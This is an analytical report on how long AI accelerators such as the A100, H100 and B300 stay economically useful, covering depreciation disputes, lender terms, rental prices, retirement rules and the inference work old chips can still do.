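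- Brightman, whose analysis Fortune (2026) describes, estimates that AI hardware loses its value over about three years. He considers it obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running cost and the cost of capital.

Brightman's definition helps an investor judge whether buying the chips was a good idea, but it can't be used to predict when the owner will switch them off. Switching a chip off doesn't recover its purchase price, so a chip can fail Brightman's test for years and still be worth running.

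### The replies

In a memo responding to Wall Street analysts, Nvidia argued that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because of how long the chips last and how heavily customers use them, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), which cites a CNBC report. Nvidia also denied any resemblance to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Usvyatsky writes. Of the two companies for which Burry gave percentages, Meta did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment and Oracle declined to comment. In November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the DealBook Summit that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

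Accounting specialists mostly side with the companies on the charge of fraud. Lengthening an asset's useful life is a change of estimate, which the companies disclose and apply to future years. To prove it was an error, a critic would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, not just that it turned out to be wrong. Usvyatsky nevertheless expected companies that depreciate GPUs over six years to shorten that period, as Amazon did. He thinks the fairer criticism is that they didn't revisit their estimates when GPUs became a larger part of the fleet.

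SiliconANGLE also took a middle position, predicting that the hyperscalers would converge on five years. It expects a GPU to train large models in its first two years, serve demanding real-time inference in the next two, and then do jobs that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. This is plausible and resembles how clouds have used ordinary servers, but it is a framework rather than data on what happened to a particular batch of GPUs. SiliconANGLE also discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients. MBI Deep Dives, the investment newsletter that published *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, had earlier warned about long schedules but changed its position after readers pushed back.

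Cooper thinks the accounting method can make depreciation charges too low in the early years, even if the assumed useful lives are realistic. American rules, unlike international ones, let a company depreciate an asset's major components together, which can have this effect in a data center because its parts last for very different lengths of time. Straight-line depreciation can also make the early charges too low, but National Law Review points out that it is only a convention and that the rules also allow methods that charge more at the start.

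### Does a faster product cycle retire old chips?

A new chip can make an old one less valuable, even though the old one still works, because customers can get the same work done more cheaply elsewhere. This depends much more on how much better the new chips are and how many people can get them than on the number of months between releases. If Nvidia released chips twice as often but each one was half as large an improvement, an old chip would fall behind at about the same speed.

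Chips don't seem to have started falling behind faster when Nvidia sped up its releases. The peak performance Nvidia lists for its chips rose by about 74% a year from the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, and by about 72% a year from the H100 to Rubin in 2026. This comparison is crude because it mixes 16-bit and 8-bit figures and ignores price and power.

The V100 also stayed in commercial use long after its successor arrived. Microsoft's Azure cloud rented it out until September 2025, about five years after Nvidia released the A100. By then, Nvidia had also released the H100 and the first Blackwell chips.

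Short supply is also a good reason to doubt the two-to-three-year life for now. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in August 2026 that supply would remain a constraint at least through the end of the company's fiscal year 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). A customer who can't get a GB200 may still want an H100, even at a quarter of the speed. But Duprey notes that the arrival of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. And if Jarc is right that investors are subsidizing demand, a drop in investment could make many old chips unprofitable at once.

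### Does a busy chip earn its book value?

Kress also said that Nvidia's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". That means the chips are busy, but it doesn't show how much money they make. In a hypothetical example, a company buys an accelerator for $30,000 and depreciates it over six years, or $5,000 a year. Power and other running costs add $1,500 a year. To cover both, the chip has to earn $6,500 a year, or about 74 cents an hour if it runs nonstop.

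Now suppose the rent falls to 50 cents an hour after three years. The chip is still busy all the time and earns $4,380 a year, or $2,880 after running costs. The company would lose money by switching it off, unless it has a better use for the power and space. But that income doesn't cover the chip's $5,000 of depreciation. Burry would be right that the schedule had overstated the company's early profits, and Nvidia would be right that the chip was fully utilized.

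Under the US accounting test described in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a company must write equipment down to what a buyer would pay if the expected future cash from it is less than its book value. The chip in the example has a book value of $15,000 after three years and will bring in only $8,640 over the next three, so it would fail the test on its own. But companies usually test groups of assets together, and a profitable group can pass even if it contains many chips like this one. Even if the company writes the chip down, the chip still makes $2,880 a year, so the company has the same reason to keep it running.

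Rajgopal, an accounting scholar, points out that old chips that still work don't prove the accounting is right, and that replacing chips quickly doesn't prove the old ones have lost their value. These points are equally good answers to the two sides of the dispute.

### So who was right?

Resale prices test depreciation schedules more directly than utilization does. National Law Review, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in December 2025 that Nvidia H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule leaves half the cost on the books after three years, so it somewhat overstated the systems' value. A three-year schedule that assumes no resale value would leave nothing on the books, although buyers were still paying substantial sums for the systems.

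Buyers paid less than half the original cost, and each schedule's error depends on how much less. If they paid 40% to 45%, a company that planned to sell after three years should have depreciated 18% to 20% of the cost each year. The six-year schedule charges 17% and the three-year schedule charges 33%. On these assumptions, the true shortfall would be only 10% to 20% of Burry's figure, or roughly $18 billion to $35 billion over the three years. It could be much larger if future chips lose value faster, or if many companies try to sell at once and push the price down.

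In 2026 the market moved against Burry. Duprey cites the data company Silicon Data, which found that rental prices for some older chips had risen as new generations arrived. But Burry's forecast runs through 2028, and high rents during a shortage don't show what a chip will earn after it ends. He looks wrong so far about the two-to-three-year life, and wrong to call the practice fraud, but his weaker claim that straight-line schedules overstate profits in the early years is probably correct. Duprey also notes that Burry's argument is about accounting lives and reported earnings, and allows for older GPUs keeping some commercial value. The chips could therefore stay in use after three years even if Burry is entirely right.

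### What lenders will accept

In 2026 a similar dispute broke out between Nvidia and lenders that it wanted to finance purchases of its chips. In August Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, partly through loans that use chips as collateral. If a borrower stops paying, the lender gets the chips, so it needs to know what they will be worth in several years.

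Nvidia has become more optimistic about how long its chips last. In its 2025 memo, it defended lives of four to six years. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the chips' productive life at seven to eight years, whereas most lenders assume a four-year cycle, according to Blake (2026) in *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal*. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, mentions a claim that Nvidia's most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade. These numbers don't all measure quite the same thing, but Nvidia gains if lenders believe the higher ones.

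Lenders mostly assume short useful lives for AI chips. The Thai news site posttoday's *Nvidia เจอ Wall Street เบรกแผนใช้ชิปค้ำประกันการกู้เงินหนุน AI* (2026) reports that a number of banks and investors use a depreciation period of only three to four years, because they don't have enough history to value older chips. In China, 科创板日报's *AI“循环融资”越来越仰赖一件事* (2026) quotes an investor who compares the chips' shelf life to that of fresh lettuce, and reports that many lenders require full repayment within three to five years because they assume the chips will be worth very little afterwards.

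When lenders do accept longer terms or larger loans, they usually want some protection besides the chips:

- **A guarantee from Nvidia.** Nvidia has offered to cover up to 25% of a project's cost if the chips lose value faster than expected. On a $1 billion project it would absorb up to the first $250 million of the unexpected loss. Bankers told Reuters that this may not be enough, and that Nvidia might have to offer guarantees on all of its deals.
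- **A contract with a reliable customer.** CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan backed by the money that Meta had contracted to pay it. Lenders then depend more on Meta's ability to pay than on the price of used GPUs.
- **Limits on selling the chips.** Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two other cloud companies, IREN and Nscale, exclude GPU servers from the usual permissions to sell equipment. CoreWeave's agreement also depreciates the GPUs over six years with no salvage value, so at least some lenders accept the longer schedule.
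- **The right to take over the cluster.** If the AI company xAI defaults on a $5 billion loan from 2025, its lenders can take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it to other companies until they get their money back, according to McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*.

The short loan terms are weak evidence that chips have short lives. A lender gets back only its principal and interest even if a chip runs for ten years, but it can lose a lot if the chip is worthless after four. It therefore makes sense for the lender to plan for a bad outcome, even one it considers fairly unlikely. Lenders also don't yet have an established market for reselling six-year-old GPU clusters after a default, whereas aircraft lenders can count on a stable group of buyers.

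The loan terms can affect where the chips are, though. If a loan bars a company from selling its GPU servers, the company has to keep them until it repays the loan or the lender permits a sale. Neither repayment nor default gives anyone a reason to destroy working chips, since a lender that takes them over will want to rent them out.

### If you need retirement dates

Cloud companies' past chip withdrawals are better evidence of service life than their depreciation schedules. *On GPU Depreciation* covers three chips launched between 2014 and 2016, the K80, P100 and P40. Azure scheduled their servers for retirement in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after launch. Azure's V100 servers lasted about seven and a half years. Google Cloud kept the P100 longer, closing its last P100 service on September 21, 2026, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. Microsoft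 and Alphabet both use six-year schedules, yet their clouds withdrew the P100 three years apart.

These dates overstate how long a typical chip served, because they run from the product's launch to the withdrawal of the last servers. A V100 that reached Azure three years after launch would have spent only about four and a half years there. A cloud may also have removed most of its V100s long before it closed the service. However, a company could still sell a chip or use it internally after withdrawing it from the public cloud. Zeoli notes that none of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. Azure may have withdrawn the V100 partly because Nvidia had removed support for that generation from CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, a month earlier.

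The schedules may still have some influence on when a company disposes of its chips. An owner who retires a server four years into a six-year schedule has to report a loss of a third of the purchase price, unless it can sell the server for that much. Waiting two more years avoids the loss, and after that the server's reported profit is higher because there is no depreciation left to deduct. Managers who care about reported profits may therefore keep mediocre servers until the schedule ends. An H100 bought at the start of 2024 on a six-year schedule would be fully depreciated at the start of 2030.

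Changes in a company's accounts can give some warning of its plans. When Amazon shortened its depreciation schedule and took a $920 million charge for retiring equipment early, it showed that it expected to replace some equipment sooner than before. Someone tracking an ungoverned generation would also need to ask Amazon what it did with the retired equipment, because another company can acquire a used server and depreciate it on a new schedule.

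## When does it pay to switch an old accelerator off?

A company that already owns a chip can ignore what it paid and compare what the chip can still earn with what switching it off would save. By this test, both the A100 and the H100 were well worth running in late 2026. The decision is harder in a data center with no spare power, because an old chip there uses power that a new one could use.

### The rule for retirement

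An owner can go through these steps for each chip:

1. Multiply the hourly rent by the share of hours for which somebody rents the chip. Subtract the hourly running cost, meaning power, cooling, space, staff and repairs. If the result is negative, switch the chip off.
2. If the result is positive and the site has spare power and space, keep the chip running. A new chip can go in beside it.
3. If the site is full, work out what a new chip would earn in the same slot after its running cost and its purchase cost. Compare the two chips per kilowatt, since the new one probably draws more power. Replace the old chip if the new one comes out ahead.

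The old chip has a big advantage in step 3 because its owner has already paid for it, while the buyer of a new chip still has to recover the purchase price.

Only costs that would stop if the chips were switched off count as running costs. If a company has leased a building until 2030 and can't sublet it, switching off the chips doesn't save the lease payments. A company that uses its chips itself can count the price of renting similar ones as their rental income.

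Whether it pays to switch off an old accelerator depends on the owner as well as the chip. An owner whose site is full can sell its A100s to somebody with spare power. An owner who can't buy new chips, perhaps because of export controls, never reaches step 3.

### An A100 in a site with spare power

An A100 probably rented for $1.00 to $1.60 an hour in autumn 2026. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* cites a December 2025 price of $1.35 from the data company Silicon Data. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) shows the A100's short-term price rising 20% between March and September.

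A running cost of about $0.40 an hour is a reasonable estimate, based on these assumptions:

- Nvidia rates its eight-GPU A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.8 per GPU. Cooling and other losses bring that to about 1.0 kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.08 an hour.
- Space and cooling equipment cost $130 per kilowatt per month, or $0.18 an hour.
- Staff, repairs and networking cost another $0.14 an hour.

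Ornn found that customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer at the start of March and 90% at the start of September, with an average of 80%. These figures cover only chips that clouds list for short-term rent, which are part of the installed base. At 80%, an A100 that rents for $1.00 an hour brings in an average of $0.80 an hour and leaves $0.40 after running costs, or about $3,500 a year. At a rent of $1.60, it leaves about $7,700 a year. Switching the chip off would save money only if the rent fell below $0.50 an hour.

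If the rent starts at $1.30 and falls by 20% a year, it reaches $0.50 in a little over four years, in early 2031. At 30% a year, it reaches $0.50 in the second half of 2029. The price of electricity makes little difference. If it tripled, the running cost would rise to only $0.56 an hour, so even the $1.00 chip would still be worth running.

Ornn's long-term prices imply a much slower decline. A five-year A100 rental costs 80.2% as much per hour as a one-month rental, and a three-year rental costs 84.2% as much. A customer could take the five-year deal, or take the three-year deal and then rent for two more years. For these to cost the same, the rent in years four and five would have to be:

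(5 × 80.2% − 3 × 84.2%) ÷ 2 ≈ 74% of the one-month price

Starting from $1.30, that is about $0.96 an hour between late 2029 and late 2031, when the A100 will be around 11 years old. But Ornn's analysts produce these long-term prices and nobody has to trade at them, so they are closer to forecasts than to market prices.

### An A100 in a full data center

Step 3 uses a long-term rental rate for the new chip, because the owner needs several years to earn back the purchase price. The table below compares three chips on that basis.

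The short-term rents for the H100 and B300 are November 28 prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The A100's is the middle of the range above. Ornn's ratios convert all three to five-year rents. The H100's power figure is based on Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server, plus the same allowance for cooling. For the B300, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 racks, or 2.1 kilowatts each. This figure is assumed to include cooling.

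The other assumptions are a running cost of $0.40 per kilowatt-hour for every chip and a price of $60,000 for a B300, including its share of the server and network. The owner wants to recover the $60,000 over five years with a 12% annual return, and expects the chip to be worth nothing afterwards. This makes the capital cost of each B300 $1.90 an hour.

| Per chip per hour | A100 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
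| Power (kilowatts) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Short-term rent | $1.30 | $2.95 | $10.85 |
| Five-year rent | $1.04 | $1.76 | $5.84 |
| Running cost | $0.40 | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| Purchase cost | – | – | $1.90 |
| Left over | $0.64 | $1.12 | $3.10 |
| Left over per kilowatt | $0.64 | $0.70 | $1.47 |

On these figures, the owner of a full site should replace both old chips, since the B300 earns about twice as much from the same power. But a plausible fall in B300 rents would reverse this. Ornn's B300 ratio dates from September 1, and long-term rents for some of Nvidia's best chips dropped by 30 to 40% in the weeks before December. If the B300's five-year rent is 35% lower than in the table, the B300 leaves only $0.50 per kilowatt, and keeping either old chip earns more. The break-even five-year B300 rent is roughly $4.10 to $4.20 an hour, or about $4.70 to $4.80 if the B300 costs $80,000 instead of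 $60,000.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of the swap. A GB300 rack needs liquid cooling, which many older buildings don't have, and the site earns nothing while engineers rebuild it.

### Power scarcity can retire old chips or protect them

A 100-megawatt site can run about 100,000 A100s, or 31,500 H100-equivalents. The same power can run about 48,000 B300s, or roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents. A company that can't get a bigger power connection can therefore more than triple its computing capacity by replacing its A100s with B300s.

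Across the whole market, scarce power can have the opposite effect. New chips can't run without a powered building to house them, so delays in building data centers limit supply and keep rents up for every chip already running.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether chips or power runs short first. New chips were very hard to get in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so an owner who retired its A100s might have had nothing to replace them with. If chips become plentiful while power stays scarce, replacement should speed up. There are early signs of this shift in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (财联社, December 1, 2026), which lists data-center bottlenecks among the reasons AI companies' demand for Nvidia chips has cooled.

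### What H100s have rented for

The H100 has the best price history of any accelerator, but no single kind of price covers the whole period. Princeton CITP gives the early peak and a Silicon Data figure for December 2025. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contract prices through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Ornn's short-term prices for August and September come from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October figure is based on actual deals with neoclouds and comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

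| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2023 | Over $8 | Peak | Princeton CITP |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn index | 정 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn index | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud deals | EconoTimes |
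| November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied short-term price | EconoTimes |

Small movements between rows don't mean much. In the October week when actual deals averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher. Advertised prices are also slow to react. According to SemiAnalysis, clouds usually leave these prices fixed for a long time, then change them abruptly when they have too many idle chips or none. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a newer index that combines prices from clouds and online marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. The overall pattern is still clear. The H100's rent fell by more than three-quarters from its peak, then recovered strongly in 2026, when the chip was four years old.

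Most publishers of these prices also make money from the market. Ornn and Silicon Data sell price data, and Ornn also runs a trading platform for computing power. SemiAnalysis sells the full version of its index to investors and arranges some rental deals. Ornn and SemiAnalysis used different methods and both found rents rising in 2026, which is reassuring, but both would probably have more customers if investors took old chips seriously as an asset.

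### Why rents rose in 2026

Demand grew too fast for H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the growth to AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and often run in parallel. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code was particularly popular, increased its annualized revenue from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Image and video generation also grew quickly.

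Agents need a lot of computing power partly because they work with long inputs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with a large open model if each request were 8,000 tokens long. For requests of 128,000 tokens, which can easily arise in coding work, they could produce only 500 million a second. Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. If that continued, demand would nearly triple relative to supply each year. But the estimate is very uncertain, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are.

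*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from the AI companies' finances. If a company's revenue grows tenfold in a year while its compute only triples, its profit margin must rise, compute must cost more, or a larger share of its compute must go to serving customers. The essay argues that all three were happening, and puts short-term compute prices more than 40% above their February low.

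A shortage of memory chips also slowed the growth of supply. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for the main kinds of server memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled purchases. Meanwhile, companies renting H100s kept them. SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and of some subletting part of their clusters.

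The September rise had a similar cause. According to 정, companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips turned to the H100 instead.

### Did the Princeton argument survive 2026?

In December 2025 rents were still close to their low. Kshirsagar, who runs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argued in *AI Chip Lifespans* that the rental market didn't support the five- and six-year lifespans companies assume in their accounts. Nvidia had told its critics that old training chips move on to inference and then to other computing work. Kshirsagar accepted this logic but thought it held only if there were many buyers, the supply of new chips didn't exceed their demand, and rents showed real demand for old hardware.

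He thought the market failed all of these tests. Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-center equipment a year, and potential second-hand buyers were a much smaller market. Anyone buying used chips would also need a powered building and skilled staff, and the companies with those were largely the ones trying to sell. He cited Tesla as an example of what a flood of new supply can do. Its used cars lost 25 to 30% of their value a year after it cut the prices of new ones.

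His main evidence was rental prices. The H100 rented for $2.10 and the A100 for $1.35, and he concluded that both rents had fallen to running cost plus a small margin. He expected H100s to become uneconomical in power-constrained data centers "at any rental price" once Blackwell was widely available.

The claim about running costs looks wrong even for December 2025. An A100 rented for $1.35 an hour, more than three times the running cost of $0.40 estimated above, so his margin could be small only if that estimate were far too low. An H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would also have done reasonably well. Rented 80% of the time at $2.10 an hour, it would leave about $9,100 a year after running costs and repay its price in 4.4 years, ignoring interest. At the November 2026 price of $2.95, it would take 2.7 years.

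The prediction about Blackwell has also failed so far. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025, yet H100 rents rose about 40% over the following year. Kshirsagar cited a Silicon Data figure that Blackwell is about 25 times as efficient. But in November customers paid only about 2.8 times as much per kilowatt for a B300 as for an H100, so they evidently don't get 25 times as much out of Blackwell on most work.

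His argument about supply has not had a proper test, though, because new chips were scarce for most of 2026. He also accepted that old chips would still sell, but at lower prices.

### CoreWeave's contract into 2029

The neocloud CoreWeave has rented out some A100s until 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, announced the contract in August 2026 and said that older chips were renting for at least as much as they did years ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. He had earlier said that when one H100 contract ended, CoreWeave immediately rented the chips out again at 95% of the original price.

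This contract is better evidence than a depreciation schedule, because a customer has committed money to it. It should also keep those chips running through a fall in the market, as long as the customer keeps paying. Although 2029 is nine years after Nvidia released the A100, a chip that CoreWeave installed in 2022 would be only seven years old by then. It's also impossible to tell from one contract how many other A100s will find customers, and Intrator naturally picks deals that make CoreWeave's old chips look valuable.

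Tom's Hardware attributes the A100's long life partly to limited power and to older buildings that can't easily take new equipment. In such a building, an A100 is worth keeping on if it earns enough to cover its running cost, even if it can't match a B300.

### How low could rents go without a shortage?

If anyone could buy as many B300s as they wanted and had somewhere to plug them in, competition would push the B300's rent down to its full cost. With the assumptions above, that is $2.74 an hour ($1.90 for the purchase and $0.84 for running it). Nobody would then pay more for an A100 than it costs to get the same work done on a B300. The size of that limit depends on what the work mostly needs:

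| Work limited by | A100s needed to match one B300 | Highest A100 rent | H100s needed to match one B300 | Highest H100 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 7.2 | $0.38 | 2.3 | $1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 | $0.69 | 2.4 | $1.15 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 | $0.76 | 3.6 | $0.76 |

The A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and the H100 about $0.64. If the shortage ended, the A100 would still be worth running for work that mainly needs memory, though with far less profit than today, but it would no longer pay for work that mainly needs arithmetic. The H100 would still cover its cost in every row. These limits assume that every chip is always busy, and idle hours would make the old chips' margins thinner.

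A new chip with the same hourly cost as the B300 but twice the arithmetic, memory and bandwidth would lower the limits further. The A100's highest rent would drop to between $0.19 and $0.38, and it would pay to switch off nearly all A100s. The H100's highest rent would be $0.38 to $0.60, which would no longer cover its running cost either. Rubin's published arithmetic and bandwidth are already more than double the B300's, but its memory is no larger, and its effect on the limits depends as much on its price as on its speed.

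More abundant power would remove the reason to replace old chips in full sites, but it would also let companies install more new chips, which would push rents towards these limits.

Demand could also fall. At 80% occupancy, the A100's rent would have to drop by about 60% from $1.30 before it paid to switch the chip off, and the H100's by about 73% from $2.95. The H100's rent has fallen by that much before, between 2023 and 2025.

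### The fall in late November

The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. 财联社 reports that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its AI data centers, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk said, however, that prices for large training clusters were still rising. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, got three- to five-year leases on B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average rent.

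Some customers are also giving up chips. Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s (自由時報, *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200*, 2026). SpaceX is offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53 (Parekh, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, 2026). Other AI developers have begun renting out servers they no longer need (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, December 3).

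Part of the excess comes from a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in Southeast Asia, which frees those chips for other customers. That effect may be temporary. Higher borrowing costs have also reduced demand. Parekh cites a June forecast by JPMorgan that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Burry wrote on November 30 that, if the reports were true, the fall in prices had only begun. He had bet against AI companies a year earlier, so he, like CoreWeave, is not neutral.

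So far the fall in rents has mostly affected newer chips. The H100's rent rose by 2.1% in the week to November 28, while the B300's fell by 5.7%. If that continues, it will weaken the case for replacing old chips in full data centers, because lower rents make a B300 harder to justify buying. But customers who can rent a B300 cheaply will eventually stop paying $2.95 for an H100. Even at the $5 that SpaceX is asking, an H200 costs 70% more than an H100 for the same arithmetic speed, so customers who don't need the extra memory still have a reason to choose the H100.

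## What work can old accelerators still do?

Old accelerators still have customers mainly because they are good at inference, at least with models that fit in their memory. They do much worse on the largest models and on long sessions with AI agents, where one of Nvidia's newest chips can do dozens of times as much work as an H100.

### Why inference is easier than frontier training

The chips in a frontier training run have to work in step, so slow chips hold up fast ones. Inference requests are mostly independent, so if a server full of A100s takes three times as long to answer one, only the person who asked waits longer. The owner can serve more people by adding servers.

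Inference also needs far less memory than training. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model), because it stores the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A finished model needs one byte per parameter in 8-bit form, or half a byte in 4-bit form. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes up about 1,120 GB during training and 70 GB or 35 GB afterwards. A single 80 GB A100 can run the finished model, but training it would take at least 14 to hold everything in memory.

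### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe the two phases of an inference request:

1. **Reading the prompt (prefill).** The model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. The chip does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it fetches from memory, so its arithmetic speed sets the pace. It also saves notes on every token, which engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again.
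2. **Writing the answer (decode).** The model writes one token at a time. For each token the chip has to fetch the parameters and the notes again, but it does only a little arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth sets the pace.

Take Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all 70 billion parameters for every token. In 8-bit form they occupy 70 GB, and an A100 reads 2.0 TB per second, so its top speed for a single answer is:

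2,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 29 tokens per second

The table repeats this for newer chips and adds the reading phase, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The notes take up about 0.33 MB per token. For the B200, the table uses the 180 GB memory figure from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, slightly less than the 192 GB Nvidia first announced.

| Llama 3.1 70B on one chip | A100 | H100 | B200 |
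|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read an 8,000-token prompt (seconds) | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Top speed for one answer (tokens per second) | 29 | 48 | 114 |
| Memory left for notes (GB) | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Conversations of 8,000 tokens that fit | 3 | 3 | 41 |
| Top speed for all of them together (tokens per second) | 77 | 129 | 1,850 |

These are theoretical limits, and real systems are slower. The A100's reading time assumes 16-bit arithmetic.

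The last row matters most to a company with many users. A chip can fetch the parameters once and use them to write the next token in every conversation it is handling, so extra conversations slow it only a little until the memory is full. The B200 has only four times the A100's bandwidth, but its memory holds many more conversations, so it produces 24 times the total output.

An owner of A100s can recover most of this loss. With the parameters in 4-bit form, one A100 has room for 17 conversations and its limit rises to about 430 tokens per second, a sixth of what a B200 could do with the same parameters. Alternatively, the eight A100s in a server can share one 8-bit copy of the model. If we ignore the time the chips spend exchanging results, the limit is then about 680 tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,900 for B200s arranged the same way. The B200 limit is just over four times as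 high, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths.

Handling more conversations at once also slows each one down. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from a system with Nvidia's new Rubin chips. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated almost 49,000 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 tokens per second. With five requests, each user got 161, and the total dropped to 804. One chip's speed advantage over another therefore depends on how quickly users want their answers.

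### What holds old chips back

**Number formats.** Unlike the V100, the A100 can multiply 8-bit integers, but it can't multiply the 8-bit floating-point numbers that many recent models use. Those numbers cover a wider range of values than 8-bit integers. The H100 added support for them, and Blackwell added support for 4-bit floating point.

A chip that lacks a number format can still run the model, but more slowly. An A100 can store parameters in 4-bit form and convert them to 16-bit numbers just before using them. This saves memory and bandwidth, which the writing phase needs, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic in the reading phase. Shorter numbers also seem to reduce quality only a little. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model from 2025, scored only very slightly better on easy math problems in 8-bit than in 4-bit form, though harder problems might show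 a bigger difference.

Most of the best models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of the model process each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In each of its expert layers, a small router picks 8 of 256 "experts" to process the token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips have to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones.

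R1 takes up 671 GB in 8-bit form, which is more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight A100s or H100s. The owner can split the model across two servers, but then the chips have to send tokens to experts in the other server over a much slower connection. Hopper chips usually have fast links only within groups of eight, and a typical network between servers carries 50 to 100 GB per second per chip. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks link 72 chips at 900 GB per second each.

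A large group of linked chips also wastes less memory bandwidth. If 32 chips share one copy of R1, each reads about 21 billion parameters per step when all the experts are busy. If the same 32 chips form four separate groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, and each chip reads about 84 billion.

**Long agent sessions.** An AI agent working on software can go through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model's notes on them (its KV cache) take up more memory as the session grows. At 128,000 tokens, the notes for Llama 3.1 70B take 42 GB, so an A100 with a 4-bit copy of the model has room for only one such session. Some newer models need much less memory for their notes. R1 uses less than a fifth as much per token, which leaves room for more sessions.

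*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long sessions with many turns now make up most commercial inference traffic. Its benchmark covers sessions of up to a million tokens, with over 95% of the input coming from cache. A chip with no room for the cache has to process the same text again.

Adding cheap storage can increase an accelerator's output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s. Without extra storage, 60% of the prompt reading repeated earlier work. When the chips could save that work to a shared pool of solid-state drives, output per chip rose 3.7-fold. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result, but the same method should also work on older chips, which have less memory than B300s.

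### How far behind is Hopper?

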